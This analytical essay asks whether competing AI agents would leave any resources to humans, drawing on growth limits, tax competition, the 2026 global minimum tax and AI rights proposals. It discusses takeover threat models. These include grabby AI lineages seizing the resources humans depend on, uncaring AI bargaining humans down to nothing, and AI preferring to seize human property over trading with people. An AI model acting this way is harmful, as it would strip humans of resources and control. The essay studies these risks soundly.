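Growth could also make the share of output needed to support humans tiny. If the economy became a million times larger and prices didn't change, everyone could keep today's standard of living for a millionth of total output. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so AIs that could use all the rest would lose very little by leaving Earth alone. An agent that spends a fixed amount on humans in a growing economy also falls behind its rivals by only a limited amount.

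Mohseni accepts that growth lets a smaller share of resources satisfy humans, but argues that this gives an uncaring AI no reason to satisfy them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* models human welfare as 1 − exp(−*sx*), where *x* is humans' share of all resources and *s* is how productive those resources are when humans hold them. Before AI, *s* is 1 and humans have all the resources. Afterwards, they are just as well off with a share of 1/*s*, which is a thousandth if AI has made resources a thousand times as productive. But if humans add nothing to production and cannot hurt the AI, it loses something by leaving them even that thousandth.

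An AI that cares about humans may leave them enough, but it might have to care a great deal. Let κ be the amount of its own goal that the AI could produce with all the resources. To leave humans enough when it has all the bargaining power, the AI must put a weight of at least κ/(κ + *s*/*e*) on their welfare and the remaining weight on its own goal. If *s* is 1,000, the minimum weight on human welfare is 0.73 when κ is 1,000 and more than 0.999 when κ is a million. These numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. But in any units, the AI has to care almost exclusively about humans if its own use for resources improves much faster than theirs.

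Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals and says it could be false. It holds if people will always need some minimum of land, food and energy, however much technology improves, while the AI's goal can use any amount. Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI with a limited goal would have little reason to harm people, since they would use so few resources. Mohseni agrees, as long as people want only to consume. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care about them enough to accept correction.

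Needing only a small share of resources may help humans more than this reply suggests. In Mohseni's model, humans who contribute nothing can still reach a deal that leaves them better off than before AI if they can impose a loss on the AI larger than the share they need. If they need a thousandth of all resources, the power to disrupt slightly more than a thousandth of the AI's output makes such a deal possible, although an AI with strong bargaining power might still give them less. Mohseni expects this power to disrupt to shrink relative to what AI can produce, but growth also shrinks the share humans need, so the outcome depends on which shrinks faster.

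### When growth has to slow

Economic growth at today's rate can't last very long compared with human history. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a calculation by Hanson, who put the world economy's doubling time at about fifteen years. At that rate, the economy would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Our galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy equal to that of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Hanson (2009) concluded in *Limits to growth* that economic growth must fall below the feasible rate of population growth within a million years.

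Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value rather than matter, so growth could continue in virtual worlds where everyone lives as an emperor. Hanson doubted that virtual experiences could be worth so much. Even if Caplan is right about value, people in virtual worlds would still need food, and the computers running those worlds would need energy that AIs could also use.

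Expanding into space postpones the limit but can't support rapid growth for long. A civilization that spreads in every direction at nearly the speed of light reaches a volume that increases with the cube of time. After *t* years, that volume grows by 3/*t* a year, which is 2 percent after 150 years and 0.3 percent after a thousand. A reader of *This Can't Go On*, an essay about these limits, counted 7,594 stars within reach after 150 years of such expansion. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would become 7,594 times larger in 34 years.

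For fast-growing AI, the resources of the solar system may therefore be the first limit that matters. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humans now use, so energy use could double about 44 times before it matched the Sun's output. At 30 percent growth a year, this would take about a century.

This limit would also end the growth race before small gifts disappeared. If wealth grows in step with energy use, an agent that gives 1 percent of its return to humans has about 74 percent as much wealth after 44 doublings as a rival that gives nothing, while an agent that gives 20 percent has 0.2 percent as much. The race would last longer if AIs also learned to do more with each unit of energy.

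After that, however, agents could no longer expand much by claiming unused resources. Most of what one agent gained would have to come from another, and agents would have more reason to take the land and sunlight that people depend on.

### After the untapped resources run out

Raymond Arnold (2025), in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, argues that humans would probably not survive this change, even under assumptions he considers very optimistic. He assumes that AI improves gradually, the first superintelligent systems are fairly nice, and defensive technology stops any one system from seizing control. The AIs may even agree to protect Earth and leave it some sunlight. But he also assumes that nobody fully solves the problem of making AI care about what people care about, and that no single authority is in charge. He guesses that most biological humans would die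 out within 10 to 80 years.

According to Arnold, some AI lineages will be "grabby", meaning they try to take as many resources as they can. Their descendants will be grabby too, so selection by growth will favor them. Nicer AIs can get what they need without taking it from humans only while the solar system still has plenty of unclaimed resources. Defenses that worked at first are unlikely to hold later against whoever claimed the most stars.

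Arnold illustrates the pressure with Factorio, a computer game in which he had to build factories on an inhabited planet. At first, the only oil he found was under an alien colony. He didn't want to destroy the colony, so he searched until he found oil somewhere else, which took a lot of time. If there had been no other oil, he would have had to either destroy the colony or give up on building his rocket.

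His dates are guesses, and he says he is very uncertain about the whole argument. If the calm lasted until AIs were using all of the Sun's energy, a timeline of 10 to 80 years would require energy use to double every 3 to 22 months, whereas doubling currently takes decades. But grabby lineages could become a danger before then, and the argument would still matter if the process took several centuries.

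One objection is that superintelligent AIs would foresee this and agree on limits first. Arnold accepts that this would solve the problem, but says they would have to do it while AIs that care about anything we value are still dominant. Fast-thinking AIs might experience hundreds or thousands of years in a single calendar year, which is enough time for lineages that care only about resources to take over.

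This reply isn't entirely convincing, because AIs that think so quickly can also negotiate quickly. Their values don't have to drift while they talk either, since computers can check copies for errors, as Shulman pointed out. A more serious problem is that lineages like Carlsmith's locusts wouldn't want limits, so the others would have to force limits on them. Arnold thinks the enforcer would have to stay more powerful than any grabby lineage forever, and be wise enough to permit changes that turn out to be good.

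One reader preferred to "muddle through", because nobody watching the first steam engines in 1712 could have planned a good path to the present, and an authority with that much power might be cruel. Arnold answered that muddling through could work if it led to lasting safeguards. Another reader thought he could reach his conclusion without evolution or grabby AIs, because human beings ran the colonial empires, and people in control of powerful AI could treat everyone else just as badly.

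A third reader pointed out that losing the race for resources doesn't have to mean extinction. If a region of space can be defended against any attack, its inhabitants lose only their chance to own the rest of the universe. The reader added that a defense might be good enough if it made the region "not worth beating". To protect Earth this way, its defenders would have to make an attacker lose more than it would gain from the planet's materials and small share of sunlight.

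## Whether law and ownership keep any slack for humans

Scarce chips, closed markets and fast growth can all leave owners with money to spare. People who own nothing benefit only if an owner shares that money or a law takes some of it for them. An owner who shares voluntarily falls behind owners who don't, but a law can require all owners to pay.

### A cost that every competitor bears

The owner with capital of 100 earns 5 a year, gives 1 to humans and ends the year with 104, while her rival has 105. If a law takes 1 from each of them and pays it to humans, both end the year with 104. She can then support humans without falling behind her rival for as long as the law lasts. Firms can also bear a cost that raises prices without falling behind, provided their rivals bear it too. When alignment added 1 to every firm's cost per unit in the nine-firm market, customers paid 0.9 of it.

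A law could also stop caring AIs from leaving the expense to one another, and they might support it because everyone would pay.

The law stops working this way if some competitors escape it. Suppose agents holding 95 percent of all wealth pay a fifth of their returns to humans, and agents holding the other 5 percent pay nothing. If everyone earns 30 percent a year and reinvests what is left, the untaxed agents hold half of all wealth after about 62 years. The human share of all returns falls from 19 percent to 10 percent by then, and to 1 percent after another 62 years. If everyone earns 5 percent instead, the untaxed agents take a little over 300 years to reach half. Humans receive a growing sum throughout, but they are worse off if the price of land or energy grows faster.

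This calculation assumes that no taxed agent moves. At a return of 5 percent, an owner who escapes a levy of 1 a year gains 20 in present value, so she leaves if moving costs her less than that. Similarly, a penalty deters evasion only if the expected loss is larger than the tax saved.

A tax is harder to escape when it falls on something that can't move, such as land or a river site, or on something that those who leave still want, such as access to customers. A country can tax sales to its own residents wherever the seller is based. This helps only as long as those residents have money to spend.

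### Forty years of tax competition

States compete for companies much as the zero-slack argument says AI agents will compete for resources. A state that lowers its corporate tax can attract capital from its neighbours, and no world government stops it. George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski showed in 1986 how this competition could leave every state with too little money for public services. Each state considers the capital it would lose by raising its tax, but not its neighbours' gain from receiving that capital.

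The average statutory corporate tax rate across countries fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to 23.5 percent in 2024, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington. Most of the decline came before 2010, and the average has hardly moved recently. A few places, such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, had no general corporate tax, but most countries kept their rates far above zero.

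Countries can tax companies that are able to move partly because companies earn more in some places than in others. If a factory earns 10 a year near its customers and suppliers but would earn only 8 in a tax haven, its host country can tax it almost 2 without giving the company a reason to leave. That difference of 2 is a location rent. Large countries can usually charge more than small ones, because they have more customers and a small country gains more from undercutting. Governments also need a corporate tax to protect their income tax. Without one, a well-paid person could set up a company, leave her earnings in it and pay no tax until she took them out.

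Companies can move profits abroad without moving their factories. A company can assign its patents to a subsidiary in a tax haven and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinational companies shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. AI agents that sell software or advice could probably shift their income just as easily, but moving a data centre would require another source of power.

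Despite lower rates, corporate tax revenue in the average member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, rose from a little over 2 percent of GDP in 1980 to nearly 4 percent in 2022. Many governments had abolished deductions when they cut rates, so companies paid tax on more of their profits. Profits also grew, and more people ran their businesses as companies. Some low-tax countries collected much more than before. Ireland, with a rate of 12.5 percent for most of the period, collected under €5 billion in corporate tax in 2014 and about €24 billion in 2023, much of it on profits that American companies earned elsewhere.

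In this case, competition lowered the tax but did not eliminate it. The evidence is less reassuring about a world of AI agents, because corporate tax pays for only a small part of what states do. Most of their money comes from taxes on wages and consumption, which move across borders much less easily than profits. AI might eliminate wages.

### The global minimum tax in 2026

In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. The tax is designed to keep groups from escaping it by moving profits to low-tax countries. If a group earns €100 in a country that collects only €5 in tax, it owes another €10, ignoring an allowance for wages and buildings. Three rules decide which country may collect that €10.

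| Rule | Who collects the missing 10 | Applies to US-headed groups under the 2026 package |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | The country where the group earned the profit | Yes |
| Income inclusion rule | The country of the parent company | No |
| Undertaxed profits rule | Other countries where the group operates | No |

If the low-tax country doesn't collect the 10, another country can, so the group saves nothing by going there. The low-tax country might as well take the money itself. Bermuda did so in 2025, when it introduced a 15 percent tax for large multinational groups.

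The last column of the table is the result of a US tax threat. Under the undertaxed profits rule, another country could tax profits that an American company had made in the United States. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* describes how the Trump administration withdrew from the project on its first day in office, in January 2025. That May, Congress proposed extra taxes on investors and companies from countries that applied the rule. In June, the G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt US-headed groups, and Congress dropped the proposal. Many other governments worried that the exemption would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

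More than 145 jurisdictions nevertheless accepted it as part of a package that the OECD announced on 5 January 2026, according to IBFD's *OECD Announces Safe Harbours and Incentive Alignment in Pillar Two Package*. Other countries can apply for the same treatment. They need a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent and a domestic minimum tax of at least 15 percent, among other conditions, according to Mondaq's *The New Pillar Two Framework*. By January, only the United States had qualified.

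Despite the exemption, American groups still pay other countries' domestic top-up taxes, and the United States taxes their foreign profits at roughly 12.6 to 14 percent. But it taxes those profits as a combined total, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* raises the possibility that foreign groups will move their headquarters to the United States to get the same treatment.

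Other countries are still implementing the global minimum tax. Indonesia has issued rules for registration, filing and enforcement (Cakra and Nugroho, 2026, *Indonesia introduces administrative framework for global minimum tax*). The participating countries plan to assess the tax's effects by 2029 (EY, 2026).

The minimum tax suggests that competitors can agree on a common cost even without a government above them. But the strongest competitor got better terms by threatening the rest. A rule that made AI agents support humans would face the same danger from the most powerful agents, whose growth would matter most.

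### Taxing AI when people no longer earn wages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood ask what governments could tax if AI did nearly all work. They distinguish two stages. In the first, people lose their wages but still account for most consumption, and governments could rely mainly on consumption taxes. In the second, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes, so human consumption becomes too small a part of the economy to be an adequate tax base. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems directly.

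Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI-owned capital to harvesting a renewable resource such as fish, because whatever humans take now can't grow. Suppose AI systems own capital of 100 that grows by 30 percent a year. If humans take 25 percent of it each year, they receive 25 at first and the capital grows by 5 percent a year. If they take 5 percent, they receive 5 at first and the capital grows by 25 percent a year. After a little over nine years, the lower tax brings in as much per year as the higher one, and from then on it brings in more. The best rate therefore depends on how heavily people discount the future.

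On this view, humans gain from letting the AIs grow. But AIs rich enough to be worth taxing might lobby against the tax and move abroad, which a fishery can't do. Whether the tax survives depends on who has power in the second stage, which the harvesting calculation leaves out.

Another proposal is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Economists generally dislike taxes on things businesses use in production, since firms may switch to less efficient methods to avoid them. But a government could collect a token tax where the customer is, even if the developer had moved its profits elsewhere. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should introduce a token tax early, because a state that depends on revenue from AI may lose its reason to look after its citizens.

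### People as the owners of AI

People who own the machines don't need anyone's generosity. In the example of copied workers, every worker ended up earning just enough to keep running, while the landowner collected 10,000 a year. If the workers are AIs and the landowner is human, fierce competition among the AIs makes her richer.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, relies on this possibility in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects some humans to keep their capital by default and have AIs invest it. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, the copying of AIs may push those wages down to subsistence, and if it doesn't, governments can tax them at more than 50 percent. He also doesn't see why competition would make AIs the owners, since a person can let AIs run her business unsupervised and still own it.

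This lets her business move as fast as one owned by an AI, but only if her AIs act in her interest. If she never checks what they do, she may not notice when they stop doing so. Her living expenses are also a handicap, but only a small one if she has plenty of capital.

The bigger difficulty is that most people own very little. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults held 2 percent of all wealth, or about $4,100 per adult. A 5 percent return on that would be about $200 a year, and even a 30 percent return would be only about $1,200.

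In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality among owners would keep growing. They think the economist Thomas Piketty's account of rising inequality was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. So far, when capital accumulated faster than the workforce grew, workers became scarce and their wages rose, which limited the share of income that went to capital. If machines can replace workers almost completely, this limit disappears. The people who start with the most capital and save the largest share of their income then pull further ahead each year. Large investors may also get better returns, since they can buy into private companies that ordinary savers can't.

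Trammell and Patel conclude that only steeply progressive taxes on capital would prevent extreme inequality, and that countries would have to coordinate them because capital can move between countries. That would require an international agreement, and the United States has just won an exemption from one of that kind.

Their argument assumes that AI can replace nearly all human work, so it weakens if enough tasks remain too complex to automate. Extreme inequality also doesn't have to mean poverty. If the economy became a thousand times larger and prices didn't change, a 1 percent tax would bring in ten times as much as all of today's output. Zvi instead objected in *Dos Capital* (2026) that the essay takes for granted that humans stay in control and that AIs keep respecting human property.

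Robin Hanson defends something close to that assumption in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell and may not share the locals' values, but she needs them to respect her property. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their savings if the robots used the same law among themselves as with humans. The robots would then have a reason to preserve that law, since they would need it to settle their own disputes.

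This would protect humans best if AIs couldn't exclude them without endangering one another's property. History suggests that property law can exclude some people. European settlers in North America had elaborate property law and enforced it among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. AIs could similarly agree to respect the property of only those agents able to defend it. Excluding humans would be harder if human and AI property were thoroughly mixed, as when both own shares in the same companies.

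### Rights for AIs

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that humans should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They expect some advanced AIs to have goals that conflict with ours. By default, this would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. An AI with no legal rights has little to lose from a conflict, since humans can already switch it off or take whatever it has.

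Trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. Suppose an AI could gain 30 once by seizing what humans own, or 2 a year by trading with them. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the yearly gain is worth 40 today, so the AI prefers to trade. If better robots reduced the gain to 1 a year, trade would be worth only 20, and the AI would gain more by seizing what humans own.

Salib and Goldstein recognize this limit and, as Mohseni notes, set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and might run no risk in attacking them. The zero-slack argument is about these AIs, since its third step assumes that humans add nothing to production. Rights for AIs could make the years before that point safer, but they might also let AIs build up wealth that they later use to outbid people for land and energy.

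*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that trade would bring wealth to humans. In its model, agents spend money on their own products or on one another's, and each wants the most benefit per period in the long run. If an AI never buys from humans, the money humans spend on its products never returns to them, so they do better to buy nothing from it. With two agents, neither buys from the other unless a dollar spent on the other's products brings at least twice as much benefit as a dollar spent on its own. If it brings three times as much, the two can settle on each spending half its money on the other's products.

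The model fixes both the amount of money and what a dollar buys. In a real market, the AIs' prices could fall until humans could afford their products, or humans could earn the money back as shareholders in the AIs. The result applies best to people who have nothing to sell and own no part of the AIs.

### Whether institutions outlast the need for people

Taxes, property and rights depend on someone enforcing them. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and markets have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies had to satisfy workers and customers, and governments had to keep the cooperation of taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, pays the taxes and fights the wars, these institutions can ignore people's interests and still function.

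Countries that live on oil revenue are the usual comparison. *Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't depend on their work. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent much of their oil income on public jobs, health care and subsidies for citizens. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that such governments can be generous without being accountable. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tends to make countries less democratic, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found no such effect.

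Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its public investment fund is now worth about $2 trillion. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But since 2016 the state has usually paid less than its own formula requires, so that it could spend the money on other things. The payment in 2025 was $1,000. If voters can't always protect a dividend written into law, people with less power could expect more cuts.

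Mohseni's bargaining model makes the problem more precise. Suppose humans need 10 percent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and an AI that doesn't care about them can produce 85 percent of its full output without their help. Human cooperation adds the other 15 percent, so any deal that leaves humans between 10 and 15 percent benefits both sides. Once the AI can produce more than 90 percent alone, no such deal exists. Making the AI more productive doesn't affect whether a deal exists unless it also makes the AI more independent or reduces the share that humans need.

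The second kind of leverage is the ability to cause losses. If the AI can produce 92 percent alone, but humans could destroy another 4 percent of its output when negotiations fail, their leverage rises from 8 to 12 percent and an acceptable deal is possible again. If the AI doesn't care about them, humans stay above their earlier level only while these two kinds of leverage together exceed the share they need.

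Leverage makes a good deal possible for humans but doesn't guarantee one. An AI with enough bargaining power gives humans only what keeps them working or what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Competition among AIs for human partners can raise the human share, but not above the value of human cooperation. If several human groups can supply the same thing, the AI can make them compete, which lowers their share until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as chip production, can therefore do well long after other humans have lost out.

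A law that penalizes an AI is one form of leverage, and it protects humans only while the penalties are large enough. Mohseni also considers laws that still bind an AI after humans have lost all leverage. Either a second AI would have to enforce them, and it would matter whether that AI cares about humans, or the constraint would have to be built into the first AI, which is a form of alignment.

Davidson gives the best reply, although he calls his notes "very rough". He grants that states may stop serving most citizens, but asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would also lose power if their AIs were aligned with them. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. Because the leaders are few, they could probably agree to limit the most destructive competition. Since the process would be gradual, people could respond as problems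 appeared. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a fairly strong reply to the claim that all humans lose, and Mohseni agrees that those who control what AI depends on can hold out the longest. It offers less to everyone else, because if a few hundred people own the machines and command the armies, the rest of humanity lives on what those people choose to give. Davidson himself considers this concentration of power a serious risk.

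The existing welfare state is more encouraging. Rich countries spend around 8 percent of GDP on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work again, and competition between countries has not ended this spending. But pensions are protected because pensioners vote, younger workers expect to become pensioners, and many of them love their parents. Humans might keep the vote, but AIs won't expect to become human pensioners, and affection would protect humans only if AIs cared about people.

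A promise to share future wealth is therefore worth more if humans obtain it while they can still stop the development of more independent AI. Mohseni recommends creating mechanisms early that commit AI to such terms, since any later bargain would reflect the AI's greater power. A public fund that bought shares in AI companies now would be a modest step of this kind, though it would still need courts to protect its ownership.

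### What happened to the horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, roughly one for every four people. Tractors, lorries and cars did their work more cheaply, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Owners bred fewer animals and sent many existing ones to slaughter. The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the early 1980s that machines might displace human workers in the same way.

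The number of horses later recovered because people began to keep them for pleasure. The American Horse Council, a trade association, estimated 9.2 million horses in 2005 and about 6.7 million in 2023. The older and newer counts don't cover exactly the same animals, but the recovery is clear. Americans had become much richer and some of them liked riding, so their slack now supports the horses.

That slack had been growing for decades while the number of horses fell. Most people who could have afforded to keep a retired farm horse spent their money on something else. The recovery mostly benefited new horses, bred for riding, showing and racing. There is now one horse for every fifty people, and owners decide how many are born and which kinds.

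Some horses do have legal protection under a 1971 act, which covers the wild horses and burros on federal land in the West. There were about 73,000 of these animals in 2025, and the government keeps another 60,000 or so in corrals and pastures. The programme costs taxpayers more than $100 million a year. This is upkeep in the full sense, since hardly anybody gets anything from the animals except the knowledge that they are alive. But the government thinks the range can support only about 26,000 of them alongside cattle and wildlife, so it limits their numbers to suit the other users of the land, rounding up thousands and giving some of the mares contraceptives.

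The analogy fails in an important way because horses never owned the farms they worked on and had no part in writing the 1971 act. People own nearly everything today, make the laws, and can see the change coming. They can also have children without an owner's permission. If they keep their property and their votes, they will be in a far better position than horses were in 1915.

The horse analogy also fails in a way that is worse for people. Most Americans who buy a horse already like horses, but nobody knows whether AIs will like people. Keeping a horse has also rarely made its owner fall behind competitors, because few people reinvest everything they earn. A family that keeps two horses grows rich a little more slowly than one that keeps none, but competition hasn't had nearly enough time for families without horses to replace families with them.

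Agents without slack can't support humans for long unless someone pays them to or a law requires them and their rivals to. Slack alone isn't enough, because someone who has it must also want to use it to support humans, or humans must have enough power to claim it.
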